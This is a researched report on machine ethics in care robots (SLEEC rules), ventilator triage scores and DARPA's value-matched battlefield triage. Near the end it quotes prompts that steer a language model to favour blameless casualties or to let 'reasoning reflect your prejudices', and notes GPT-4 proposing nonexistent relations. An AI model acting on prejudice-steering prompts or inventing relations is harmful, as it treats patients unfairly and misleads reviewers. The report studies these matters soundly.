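A SLEEC rule states a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norm, with its exceptions, in machine-readable form. Researchers at the University of York developed the approach, later with partners at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, so that ethicists, lawyers, clinicians and engineers could decide how a robot should behave before it is deployed. The robot follows instructions of the form "when X happens, do Y, unless Z", whereas the Andersons' robot learns a principle from cases and the Dublin robot multiplies values by weights.

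Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, present the method as a proof of concept. Their example is a robot under development that helps a person get dressed at home. The robot has cameras and voice recognition, controls the curtains and lights, and is connected to a human support team. The user wears a smart watch that detects falls.

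### From a principle to a rule

The method has five stages:

1. The people involved choose the relevant principles. They start from Ross's duties and add others from law, professional codes and cultural sources, without ranking them in advance.
2. They link each principle to something the robot can do. "Autonomy" is too abstract to program, so they pick a stand-in, such as the user's spoken instructions, which voice recognition can pick up. They then write a default rule.
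3. They look for other norms that the default rule might violate.
4. If two norms conflict, they decide which matters more in that situation and write an exception.
5. They record how the exception affects each principle, and go back to stage 3 in case it has created a new problem.

The dressing robot's default rule, based on autonomy, is to open the curtains when the user tells it to. But she may be undressed, and people outside could see her. Townsend and colleagues therefore add an exception to protect her privacy, under which the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells her why. The refusal might upset her badly, which is also a harm, so they add another exception that has the robot open the curtains if she is highly distressed.

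In the SLEEC language, the core of this rule could look as follows (the time limits are invented):

```
when CurtainRequest then OpenCurtains within 5 minutes
  unless undressed then not OpenCurtains within 5 minutes
  unless highlyDistressed then OpenCurtains within 1 minute
```

Capitalised names are events, which happen at an instant. The others are measures, which are facts the robot can look up when needed. If both exceptions apply, the last one takes precedence, so the robot opens the curtains for a user who is undressed and highly distressed. The robot's explanation would need a separate rule.

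This rule treats a calm woman worse than a distressed one. Even if she knows that her window faces an empty field and doesn't mind, the robot refuses until she is upset enough. People can normally waive their privacy, so the rule would be better with an exception for a user who confirms her request. The robot's response also changes abruptly at whatever level of distress counts as "high". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes expressing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, which allows degrees. METHAD's builders preferred a fuzzy map to rules for much the same reason. However, degrees make it harder to tell from reading a rule what the robot will do.

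The finished rule doesn't mention privacy or autonomy. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes "unless" clauses as prioritizing or limiting such principles, depending on the context. But the people who wrote the clauses weighed those principles, so in Moor's terms the robot is close to the border between implicit and explicit agents.

### Checking the rules before the robot runs

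People from different professions who write rules separately can easily contradict each other. In 2023, Sinem Getir Yaman and colleagues published SLEECVAL, a tool that checks for such contradictions. It translates the rules into a process algebra, a mathematical language for describing events in time, and then compares them in pairs, as Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu explain in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025).

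Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, examine the whole set of rules at once. Their software turns the rules into logical formulas and searches for a sequence of events that makes all of them true. If no such sequence includes the event that triggers a particular rule, that rule can never apply without someone breaking a rule. The software also looks for conflicts that arise only in particular situations, and for three other kinds of fault, which versions of the dressing robot's rules can illustrate:

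- **Redundancy.** One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request if the user is dressed. Two others together require it to send a signal at once and open them within 20 minutes of the signal. The 30-minute rule adds nothing, although it would if the 20 minutes became 40.
- **Over-restriction.** After a fall, the robot must call support within 10 minutes, and after calling it must leave the user within 15. It therefore has to leave at most 25 minutes after the fall, so it cannot stay for the 30 minutes that its designers want.
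- **Insufficiency.** A rule to open the curtains on request "unless undressed", with nothing after the exception, cancels the duty to open them but does not forbid it. A robot that exposed an undressed user would still comply.

The software can find the last two faults only if someone has specified what the robot must be able to do or must never do.

### A fall, a refusal and a fire

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) works through a conflict between two rules for ALMI, a prototype robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The smoke rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The fall rule requires it to call within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, but if she does not assent, it must not call for four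 minutes.

Suppose she falls at 12:00 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01. The smoke rule requires a call by 12:03, while the fall rule forbids one until 12:04, so the robot has to break one of them. If the alarm sounds at 12:03 instead, the robot can wait until just after 12:04 and still meet its deadline of 12:05. The conflict arises only if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall, which makes it easy to miss when reading the rules. (Calinescu and colleagues also describe the ban as lasting three minutes, but the rule they print has four.)

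They suggest shortening the ban to one minute. A two-minute deadline is then longer than the ban, so the robot can call between 12:01 and 12:02 even if the alarm sounds the moment she falls.

This makes the rules consistent but removes most of the protection for the user's refusal. Even without a fire, the robot has to respect her refusal for only one minute, after which neither rule stops it from calling. Letting the smoke rule override the fall rule would have left her the full four minutes. Calinescu and colleagues describe a safeguard in the running robot that gives the smoke alarm this priority, so the shorter ban seems unnecessary.

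Checking the whole set of rules against the robot's purpose revealed a worse fault in the original fall rule. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbade the robot to call for help when she needed it most. The repaired rule applies the ban only if she is responsive and does not assent. The robot must therefore be able to tell whether she is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether she answers. But a woman who has hit her head and mumbles "no" when the robot offers to call for help still counts as responsive, so the ban applies. The rule treats her answer as an autonomous choice, and this robot, like the Andersons', has difficulty telling whether a refusal is considered.

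Engineers can also check a model of the robot against the rules. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, a design lets the robot finish fetching ingredients for a meal before it deals with a fall. The software finds a sequence of events in which five minutes pass before the call, one more than the rule allows. The engineers can then change the design, but checking the model cannot show that the real robot will notice the fall.

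### Who wrote the rules and what they got wrong

Feng and colleagues evaluated their checker on nine case studies, from care robots to drones that detect tree diseases. Eight people wrote 233 rules, which contained 62 problems, or about one for every four rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) also reports eight participants and 233 rules, but only 40 problems. Two of its participants were engineers, and the other six came from medicine, law, psychology, philosophy, ethics and safety analysis. Even the lower figure suggests that competent professionals make mistakes in short rules and would not find them by reading. No participant was listed as a care worker or a user of a care robot, although Townsend and colleagues want both to take part.

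The participants found the error reports difficult because each one listed the value of every measure at every moment, and the average case study had about 25 measures. Kolyakov and colleagues removed the irrelevant measures and tested the new version with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. Each used the old version for some case studies and the new one for others. The average time to understand and fix a problem fell by 43 per cent for conflicts and 52 per cent for insufficient rules. These percentages are rough because only four people took part, and some of the gain came from automatic code completion. The test measured how quickly people repaired the rules, not whether the repairs were good, which matters given what happened to the fall rule.

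Kleijwegt and colleagues use a language model to explain conflicts in plain words to people who cannot read the checker's output. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, use one to supply common sense that the checker lacks. Suppose one rule requires a robot to mute its notifications when the battery is low, and another requires it to send the user a warning. The checker reports no conflict because it treats event names as meaningless labels, but GPT-4 recognised that the two actions exclude each other.

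In their system, the model proposes such relations, a logical filter removes proposals that contradict each other, and people review the rest before the checker uses them. The review is necessary because the model tended to propose relations that did not exist. The researchers also found the model's stated confidence scores artificial and inconsistent, so the scores did not help.

### DAISY, the hospital-triage robot

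DAISY is a prototype robot that assists with the first assessment of patients in an emergency department. According to the University of York's *DAISY* page, the team chose a rule-based design for patient assessment so that people could see how it reaches its decisions. The SLEEC rules cover how the robot should treat the patient. The four samples that Feng, Marsso and colleagues published amount to this:

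- On meeting a user, examine her state.
- On meeting a user, find out whether she trusts DAISY.
- On meeting a user, examine her within 30 minutes, unless she is stressed.
- On meeting a user of a certain religion, do not examine her, unless she directs otherwise or there is a medical emergency.

The exception for stress includes no alternative action, though many patients in an emergency department are stressed. Unless another rule covers stressed patients, the robot could leave them unexamined indefinitely and still comply.

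The rule about religion has a less obvious fault. It forbids an examination only at the moment of meeting, because in this language a response without a time limit applies at the instant of the trigger. A robot that examined the patient a minute later would obey all four rules. The checker would accept this rule, although the writer presumably meant to forbid more. If she extended the ban to 30 minutes, the checker would find a conflict with the deadline for examining any unstressed patient of that religion, except where the patient directed otherwise or there was an emergency.

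York Hospitals' *Scarborough Hospital introduces DAISY, the robot-assisted triage system* (2025) announced DAISY's arrival in the emergency department that March. The trial registry ISRCTN describes a feasibility study at this one site, in which researchers would approach 100 patients to find out whether they accept the robot. Patients might accept a robot that triages poorly, so its accuracy must be tested against correct triage decisions. The University of York team reports that it lacked suitable records for this because the available data contained other information in place of the triage assessments.

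### Consistent rules can still be wrong

Calinescu and colleagues want AI agents to be "demonstrably aligned with human norms and values". Their methods can show that a robot is able to obey all its rules at once and that a model of it does so, but not that the rules are good. Townsend and colleagues, for example, have a rule that the robot should close the curtains before dressing the user, unless she lives on the third floor or above. Under another rule, it refuses to open the curtains if she asks while she is undressed. On the third floor, the robot may therefore dress her with the curtains already open, but it won't open them for her if they are closed. That makes little sense, yet the rules pass a consistency check because the robot can obey both.

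Translating a rule into the formal language can also defeat its purpose. The curtain rule has an exception for distress because a refusal might upset the user. But in the version of the language that Feng, Marsso and colleagues describe, the robot checks the conditions when the triggering event occurs. If the user is calm when she asks and becomes distressed because the robot refuses, the exception doesn't apply until she asks again. People would probably discover this problem by acting out the scene with the robot.

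Townsend and colleagues accept that no set of rules will ever be complete. They would stop adding exceptions when further refinement no longer seems relevant, which is sensible, but the stopping point depends on who takes part in the decision. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues translate the rules into logic that robot software can run. They likewise consider an ethical review of the whole system essential.

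The checkers contain mistakes too. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025) reports that translating SLEEC problems for another solver, cvc5, exposed several errors in the original encoding. Disagreements between the two programs revealed one error that would otherwise have been hard to notice.

### Written rules and learned principles

Both written rules and the Andersons' learned principles let people trace a robot's action to its source. A learned clause comes from an ethicist's cases, and a SLEEC exception comes from a concern that somebody raised. The exception also has a note listing which principles it helps or harms. Written rules are easier to correct. A daughter who objects to the third-floor exception can ask the home to delete that line, whereas changing a learned clause requires a new case and may alter the robot's answers elsewhere. However,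 the note on an exception can record that its writers gave privacy priority over autonomy without showing that they were right to do so.

Learned principles have an advantage in unforeseen cases. Suppose a home writes a SLEEC rule that the robot must notify a nurse within ten minutes if a resident refuses an essential medicine. If nobody adds a new heart drug to the list of essential medicines, the rule does not require the robot to notify a nurse when a resident refuses it. The Andersons' Nao worked out when to notify from the harm that its overseer had entered for each medicine, so it did not need a separate list. A principle can rank any options that someone can score, including combinations that no ethicist has considered, though the ranking may be wrong. If no SLEEC rule applies, the robot falls back on its ordinary programming, which may take no account of ethics.

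A robot could also ask the user what to do. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) look to such exchanges to resolve conflicts between values in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*. This would work for the woman at the curtains, who can explain that nobody can see in, but the woman unconscious on the floor cannot answer, so the designers have to decide in advance what the robot should do for her. If the people involved cannot agree on the rules, Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the robot and consider that a good outcome.

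## Ventilator scores: triage principles in official use

A hospital with too few ventilators has to choose which patients get one, whereas a team that can't agree on rules for a care robot can cancel the robot. In 2020, American states and hospitals prepared for such a shortage by adopting point systems that ranked patients for intensive care. People would apply these protocols, with a doctor working out each score from test results and a prognosis, so the protocols are not explicit ethical agents in Moor's sense. But like the systems described so far, they score several considerations and combine the scores by a fixed rule. They also became official policy, so lawyers, disability campaigners and statisticians had reason to examine them closely.

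### The Pittsburgh model

The physician Douglas White and three colleagues published the original version of one such protocol in 2009, and a University of Pittsburgh team updated it for the pandemic. In March 2020, Suresh reported on the Pittsburgh medical centre's own website that hundreds of hospitals had adopted the protocol or were adopting it (*How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?*).

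The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (2020) gives each patient a score with two parts. The first estimates her chance of leaving hospital alive, using the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points for problems in each of six areas: the lungs, circulation, kidneys, liver, blood clotting and brain. A SOFA total below 6 adds 1 point to her priority score, 6 to 8 adds 2, 9 to 11 adds 3, and 12 or more adds 4. The second part adds 2 points if doctors expect her to die within five years even if treatment succeeds, or 4 if they expect her to die within one. The patient with the lowest total goes first.

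A triage officer, a doctor who is not treating the patient, calculates the score. The policy forbids her to use any principle that is not in the document, so in this respect she must behave like a program. Patients and families can appeal against the first allocation only if they think the team miscalculated the score or misused a tie-breaker.

The team changed several of the points a year later, in the University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021). Each element has a principle behind it:

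| Element | Principle | April 2020 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving hospital alive | Save the most lives | 1 to 4 points | 1 to 4 points |
| Life expectancy under five years | Save the most years of life | +2 | Dropped |
| Death expected within a year | Save years of life (2020); favour near-term survival (2021) | +4 | +4 |
| Essential work during the emergency | Repay people who took risks for others | Deduction or tie-breaker | −1 |
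| Home in a highly disadvantaged area | Offset existing injustice | None | −1 |
| Age | Give everyone a chance to live through life's stages | Tie-breaker for the younger | Tie-breaker for the younger |
| Lottery | Give equal chances | Last tie-breaker | Last tie-breaker |

METHAD could leave justice out, but a protocol for sharing ventilators has to take a view on it.

### Two patients and one ventilator

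Suppose one ventilator is left. A woman of 66 has a SOFA score of 7 and no life-shortening disease. A man of 50 has a SOFA score of 5, but his doctors expect heart disease to kill him in about four years even if he recovers. Under the 2020 points, she scores 2 + 0 = 2 and he scores 1 + 2 = 3, so her lower score gets her the ventilator. If the hospital drops the 2 points for a life expectancy under five years, as the Pittsburgh team later did, his score falls to 1 while hers stays at 2, and he gets the ventilator.

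The hospital could also reverse the order without changing any points. The 2020 policy lets it either rank patients by raw score or sort them into three colour-coded groups. The team considers both methods reasonable, but two hospitals following the same policy could choose different patients. The top group covers scores from 1 to 3, so it includes both patients. Age is then the first tie-breaker, in bands of 12–40, 41–60, 61–75 and over 75, and the man gets priority.

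The points also contain judgements that are hard to see without mortality data. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, studied the records of 95,549 patients in American intensive care units in 2014 and 2015. Among white patients, 3.8 per cent of those in Pittsburgh's best SOFA band died in hospital, compared with 12.4, 23.8 and 50.1 per cent in the three successively worse bands. One priority point thus represents about 9 percentage points of extra risk between the two best bands and 26 between the two worst.

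Expected death within a year adds 4 points, more than the 3 that separate the best SOFA band from the worst. A patient with mild organ failure and less than a year to live (1 + 4 = 5) therefore ranks behind someone in the worst band with no such illness (4), who has only about an even chance of surviving. That makes sense if the aim is to save years of life, but probably not if it is to save lives. Maryland's 2021 protocol, as described in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (2024), adds 3 points instead of 4, so a patient in the best band with less than a year to live would tie with an otherwise healthy patient in the worst band, and a lottery would decide between them.

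### The disability complaints

In 2020, disability organisations complained to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) about several states' plans. HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) describes a complaint about criteria that Alabama had adopted in 2010. These allegedly allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with profound intellectual disabilities or "moderate to severe dementia", and appeared to allow age cut-offs as well. Alabama had issued new guidelines in February 2020, but the old criteria were still on some of its web pages. The state agreed to remove them, to say publicly that they were not in effect, and not to write similar ones.

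According to HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020), campaigners objected that the state's guidelines listed particular disabilities that would lower a patient's priority score, without requiring an individual assessment. Pennsylvania removed the automatic penalties and required individual assessments. The Pittsburgh policy of the same month had already avoided listing diseases, on the advice of disability experts, because doctors might apply such a list as a blanket judgement.

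Tennessee revised its plan in June, as HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) records. Utah's changes in August went furthest into the formula itself. HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) lists them:

- Hospitals may no longer consider long-term life expectancy.
- They may not give a patient lower priority because she would need more resources or need them for longer.
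- They should not reallocate a ventilator that a patient brought from home.
- They should adjust the score for short-term survival if a disability would otherwise distort it.

The last change matters because SOFA measures brain function with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which includes how well a patient speaks. A man who has never been able to talk but is otherwise fully alert gets 1 out of 5 for speech and 11 out of 15 overall, which adds 2 points to his SOFA score. If his other organs contribute 4, his total rises from 4 to 6 and he drops out of the best band. His lifelong disability is counted as a sign that he is more likely to die, although nobody designed the scale to penalise him.

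HHS closed the Alabama, Pennsylvania and Utah cases without finding liability, so they do not establish that the original plans broke the law. HHS also did not object to triage formulas in principle. Roger Severino, who directed its civil rights office, encouraged states to adopt clear triage policies within legal limits.

The Pittsburgh team moved in the same direction as Utah when it dropped the penalty for a life expectancy under five years. Its 2021 policy gives a patient expected to live three more years the same priority as one expected to live thirty, other things being equal. The team explained that disability and poverty shorten lives, so counting long-term life expectancy would penalise disabled and poor people twice. It kept age as a tie-breaker, even though HHS's *Civil Rights and COVID-19* advises that general permission to use age distinctions is usually inappropriate because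 each provider must justify them individually.

### Equal scores, unequal risks

The argument for using SOFA is that patients with equal scores have roughly equal chances of survival. Miller and colleagues tested whether this holds for both Black and white patients, using data from 111,885 admissions at 118 hospitals. Black patients accounted for about 15 per cent of the admissions. The median SOFA score was 4 in both groups, so the score looked fair at first.

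But Black patients were less likely to die than white patients with similar scores. In Pittsburgh's best band, 2.7 per cent of Black patients died, compared with 3.8 per cent of white patients. After adjustment for differences between hospitals, the odds of death were 35 per cent lower for Black patients in that band (odds ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.74) and 22 per cent lower in the worst band (0.78, 0.66 to 0.92). Protocols from New York and Maryland, which draw the bands differently, had the same problem.

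Miller and colleagues then raised the SOFA cut-off for Black patients until the average risk of death among eligible patients was the same in both groups, which took 2 points. In a severe shortage, when only patients in Pittsburgh's highest-priority band would get a ventilator, this change would have made another 2,601 admissions eligible, or 15.6 per cent of all admissions of Black patients. They classify these patients as inappropriately deprioritised.

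That probably overstates the error. By the study's own counts, 9.4 per cent of those 2,601 Black patients died, compared with 11.1 per cent of white patients with the same scores of 6 and 7, so SOFA made the Black patients look sicker than they were. But only 3.8 per cent of the white patients ranked ahead of them, in the best band, died, so those white patients did have a better chance of survival on average. Equalising the average risk of two groups is a different aim from saving the patients most likely to survive.

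SOFA doesn't include race, so the difference must come from its other inputs. The most likely source is creatinine, a waste product in the blood that SOFA uses to measure kidney failure. Black patients have higher creatinine on average than white patients whose kidneys work equally well. In this sample they were also more likely to have a history of kidney disease (20 per cent against 12), and a long-standing kidney problem can raise the score of someone whose kidneys haven't suddenly got worse. At the same kidney score, Black patients had 9 per cent lower odds of death. However, the error in the blood-clotting component was in the opposite direction, and Miller and colleagues concede that they could not establish what caused the overall difference.

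Their patients were in hospital years before COVID-19. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* examined 2,320 patients in the Yale health system in 2020 and found that Black patients had greater odds of scoring 6 or more, a score outside Pittsburgh's best band. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores among Black COVID-19 patients, but no significant difference in deaths. SOFA may have been a poor predictor of death from COVID-19. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (2024) found that only 33 per cent of COVID-19 patients with a score of 6 or more died, although many guidelines used that threshold to identify people unlikely to survive.

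A perfectly accurate score could still be unfair. People who have had bad housing and little medical care tend to arrive at hospital sicker, so ranking patients by their chance of survival puts them further back. In 2021 the Pittsburgh team responded by deducting a point from the scores of patients from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods, to raise their priority. The team used addresses because there are legal and political barriers to using a patient's race, and because staff can look up an address in less than a minute. However, rich patients in poor neighbourhoods get the deduction, while poor patients in rich neighbourhoods don't. The deduction is also large enough to cancel out a whole band of risk.

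The team also recommended replacing SOFA with a more accurate score called LAPS2, though LAPS2 also overestimates Black patients' risk of death. The revised policy wrongly gives the range of possible scores as 1 to 8. An essential worker from a disadvantaged area with a low risk of death would score 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

### Is a doctor's judgement any fairer?

Defenders of written protocols reply that unaided bedside judgement can be worse and is harder to inspect. A doctor may favour her own patient, or the one whose family is in the corridor, and afterwards nobody can check how she weighed the alternatives. The Pittsburgh team takes the decision away from treating doctors partly to make it more objective and to spare them divided loyalties.

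The second half of this reply is clearly right. Campaigners could object to Pennsylvania's penalties because the state had written them down, and Miller and colleagues could apply three protocols to more than 100,000 past admissions. Nobody can challenge or test a doctor's intuitions in these ways. The 2021 Pittsburgh policy adds a regular review, in which people outside the triage team look for disparities by race, income and disability.

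It is less clear that bedside judgement would be more biased, because Miller and colleagues did not compare SOFA with doctors' own choices. The protocols also leave much to judgement. Someone has to predict whether a patient will die within a year, and if that prediction is too pessimistic, the patient is wrongly penalised 4 points. An appeals process that mainly checks the arithmetic will not easily catch this error.

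A mistake in a formula can also affect more patients than one doctor's prejudice, because a badly chosen threshold applies in every hospital that copies it. That is a good reason to test a formula on past records before adopting it.

### Lungs and kidneys

Software already does the ranking when hospitals allocate organs. In 2020 the Pittsburgh team cited the American rules for lung transplants as a precedent for counting how long a patient will live after treatment. The national transplant network replaced those rules in March 2023 with a composite allocation score out of 100. At its launch, the maximum points were:

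- 25 for the risk of dying on the waiting list
- 25 for expected survival after the transplant
- 20 for being under 18
- 15 for blood type, height and immune sensitivities that make a donor hard to find
- 10 for how efficiently the organ can reach the patient
- 5 for having once donated an organ

The network asked patients, professionals and members of the public to compare these goals in pairs, then used their answers and computer simulations to set the weights. After the launch, monitoring showed that candidates with blood type O were getting fewer transplants than intended, so the network revised the scale for blood type that September.

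In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) took their weights entirely from public judgements. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm finds the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, but several sets often tie. The researchers wanted a principled way to choose between the tied sets.

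In the first survey, 100 online workers said which features of a patient should matter. They most often named age, which the question had given as an example, followed by health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 workers then chose between imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Each worker judged all 28 pairs of the eight resulting patient types.

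A statistical model turned the choices into a score *p* for each type, so that the chance that someone chooses type *i* over type *j* is *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). The young, healthy, light drinker scored 1 and the young, healthy, heavy drinker 0.103. The model therefore predicts that people would choose the first over the second about 91 per cent of the time (1/1.103). The old, heavy drinker with cancer scored 0.003.

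These numbers measure how often people prefer one patient to another, not how much more it matters to save that patient. Freedman and colleagues therefore used them only to break ties, never to reduce the number of transplants. In simulations of five years of matching, the algorithm still matched patients of the top type nearly twice as often as those of the bottom type. Without the weights, it had matched every type about 62 per cent of the time. Almost all of the difference was among patients whose blood types made them hard to match. As in the Pittsburgh colour groups, a rule used only to break ties can affect who gets treated.

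When the researchers replaced the weights with values from 0.993 to 1 in the same order, the results were nearly the same, so the exact weights hardly mattered. This doesn't justify the order itself, which is open to dispute. The workers penalised heavy drinking more than cancer in remission, perhaps because they blamed the drinkers (a tendency that DARPA's battlefield programme later measured in individuals). Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights on real patients. They want doctors, patients and donors to help set any weights for a real exchange.

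### Plans that hospitals rarely had to use

Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reported in 2021 that no hospital had yet needed to use its crisis standards, although many were close to running out of resources. Miller and colleagues mention that Los Angeles County nearly activated its plan. Idaho declared crisis standards statewide that September, but a declaration also covers milder measures, such as treating patients in converted rooms, so it doesn't show that anyone lost a ventilator because of a score. The evidence about fairness comes from applying the protocols to old records, and nobody knows how closely exhausted triage teams would have followed the protocols.

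Researchers were still testing the pandemic protocols in 2026. *Simulating crisis triage* (2026) models a protocol that combines SOFA from the first Pittsburgh version with the deduction for disadvantage from the second, and reassesses each patient every three days.

Others have tried to improve the prediction of death. In one group of hospital patients in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (2025), SOFA predicted that 23.6 per cent of Black patients would die, but 20.5 per cent did. Adding age to the score lowered that prediction to 22.7 per cent and also made the prediction for white patients more accurate. But it would make age part of every patient's score, whereas the Pittsburgh team had used age only to break ties. An updated score, SOFA-2, may need less correction. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (2026) found that its accuracy was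 similar across recorded racial groups. But SOFA-2 underestimated deaths among the 14 per cent of patients with no recorded race, and a hospital can't check whether a score is fair to a group it hasn't identified.

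## DARPA's In the Moment programme: battlefield triage matched to a person's values

In the Moment, a programme run by the US military's research agency DARPA, builds triage systems that copy the values of a particular person. If a medic tends to treat blameless casualties before those who caused their own injuries, her system should do the same. Another medic's system may rank the same casualties differently, whereas a ventilator protocol should give patients the same ranking whichever doctor applies it. The systems are research prototypes, and the programme has tested them on casualties in written scenarios and simulations.

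### Why copy a person?

DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) sets out the reasoning. Engineers normally test software by comparing its answers with ones that people agree are correct. On the battlefield, experienced people facing the same situation may choose differently, so there is often no agreed answer to test against. Matt Turek, then the programme's manager, also rejected building one fixed set of risk values into the software, because combat situations and commanders' intentions change too quickly.

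DARPA therefore planned to measure how trusted people make hard decisions and to build software that decides as they would. Triage professionals would see decisions from the software and from a human colleague, without knowing which was which, and choose which one they would delegate to. Turek defines trust as this willingness to delegate in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (2024). DARPA chose triage because experts disagree about it, although the Andersons would keep machines out of questions on which ethicists disagree.

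DARPA took its standard of success from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so researchers count a program as comparable to them if its line falls within the spread of theirs. The radiologists' lines probably cluster around the organ's real edge, but medics' opinions about whether a reckless driver should wait for treatment may not cluster around any answer. Some of the experts' answers can also be plainly wrong. If a third of medics favour their own unit, software that favours it too falls well within the spread.

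Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), who worked on the programme, also argue in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* that human oversight can cause unacceptable delays when there are only seconds to decide. After the 2017 shooting in Las Vegas, for example, one hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds. The need for speed is a good reason to automate some triage decisions, but a machine could follow a published protocol just as easily as it could copy a medic.

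### Measuring a medic's tendencies

A decision-maker attribute is a measured tendency in how a person makes hard choices, such as giving weight to a casualty's blame. The programme has used several lists of them. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, published the Medical Triage Alignment dataset, which has 62 scenarios covering six attributes:

| Attribute | What a high scorer does | Scenarios |
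|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follows the rules even when that seems wasteful | 3 |
| Fairness | Treats people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers outcomes that vary less, even if they are somewhat worse on average | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours casualties who behaved well or did not cause their own injuries | 12 |
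| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people, even if some go without care | 21 |

A later study of military medics used only four attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define them roughly as follows:

- merit focus, how far someone prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation;
- affiliation focus, how far someone prioritises patients by how closely they are connected to her own military unit;
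- personal safety, how far someone puts her own safety first when triage is dangerous;
- search or stay, how far someone looks for more casualties instead of treating the ones she has.

Merit focus is close to moral desert, and search or stay is roughly continuing care in reverse.

The six older attributes overlap, and two of them conflict. Fairness, as Hu and colleagues define it, rules out valuing people by their past actions, while moral desert requires valuing them that way. Nobody can score high on both in a scenario about a guilty casualty, so a system given a high target for each could not match both.

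Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled each answer as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. Some labels are debatable, although the scientists wanted them to be obvious. In one scenario, six wounded people reach a field hospital where the medic has only an inexperienced assistant. She can treat three herself and leave the other three to him, which gives her patients a high chance of survival and his a low one, or they can treat all six together, which gives everyone a moderate chance. Hu and colleagues label the first option as the risk-averse choice.

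Suppose the chances of survival are 90 and 10 per cent if she splits them, and 50 per cent each if she does not. Either way, three people survive on average, but the number varies less if she splits them (a standard deviation of about 0.7 against 1.2). The label therefore fits the definition. A medic could still reasonably think it riskier to leave three people with someone who will probably lose them.

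Researchers build a real person's profile by giving them a series of short scenarios, called probes, each designed to bring out one attribute. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) represent each attribute as a probability distribution, because the same medic may put blame first in one case and ignore it in another. Their preliminary analyses suggested that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per scenario. They used fewer, and turned the answers into a smooth curve by placing a small bump around each one and adding up the bumps.

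The smoothing makes profiles easier to compare but adds no information about the medic. Suppose she would favour the blameless casualty in 70 per cent of cases. If she answers ten probes, there is about a 15 per cent chance that she favours him in half or fewer, which would make her look indifferent or even inclined the other way. With 40 probes, the chance that she favours him in half or fewer is under 1 per cent.

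Cohn and colleagues compare a program with a person using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if their two distributions are identical and grows as the distributions become more different. This measure can miss disagreements about particular casualties. If a medic and a program each favour the medic's own unit in half of all cases, but never in the same ones, their distributions are identical even though they disagree in every case.

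### The thief and the person who tried to stop the thief

The simplest way to steer a language model towards an attribute is to describe it in the model's instructions. Kitware, a software company under contract to DARPA, built a tool for comparing this method with others. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the tool with a case in which a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The thief's injuries are more serious, and the system must choose whom to treat first.

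Mistral-7B, a small language model, treats the thief first when given general instructions to rely on medical knowledge, citing the severity of the injuries. The researchers then replace these with instructions for high moral desert, which tell the model to favour patients who were helping others or were blameless, and allow it to withhold resources from people hurt during "nefarious activities". The model now treats the other person first, citing their greater "moral merit".

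Either answer can be correct in this framework, depending on the target. The instructions for low moral desert suggest going by medical urgency, which would put the thief first again. The instructions for low fairness are to favour people the model regards as more significant or useful, and they include the line "your reasoning should reflect your prejudices". *DecisionFlow* (2025), a later paper that uses the same six attributes, calls their high and low settings "target biases".

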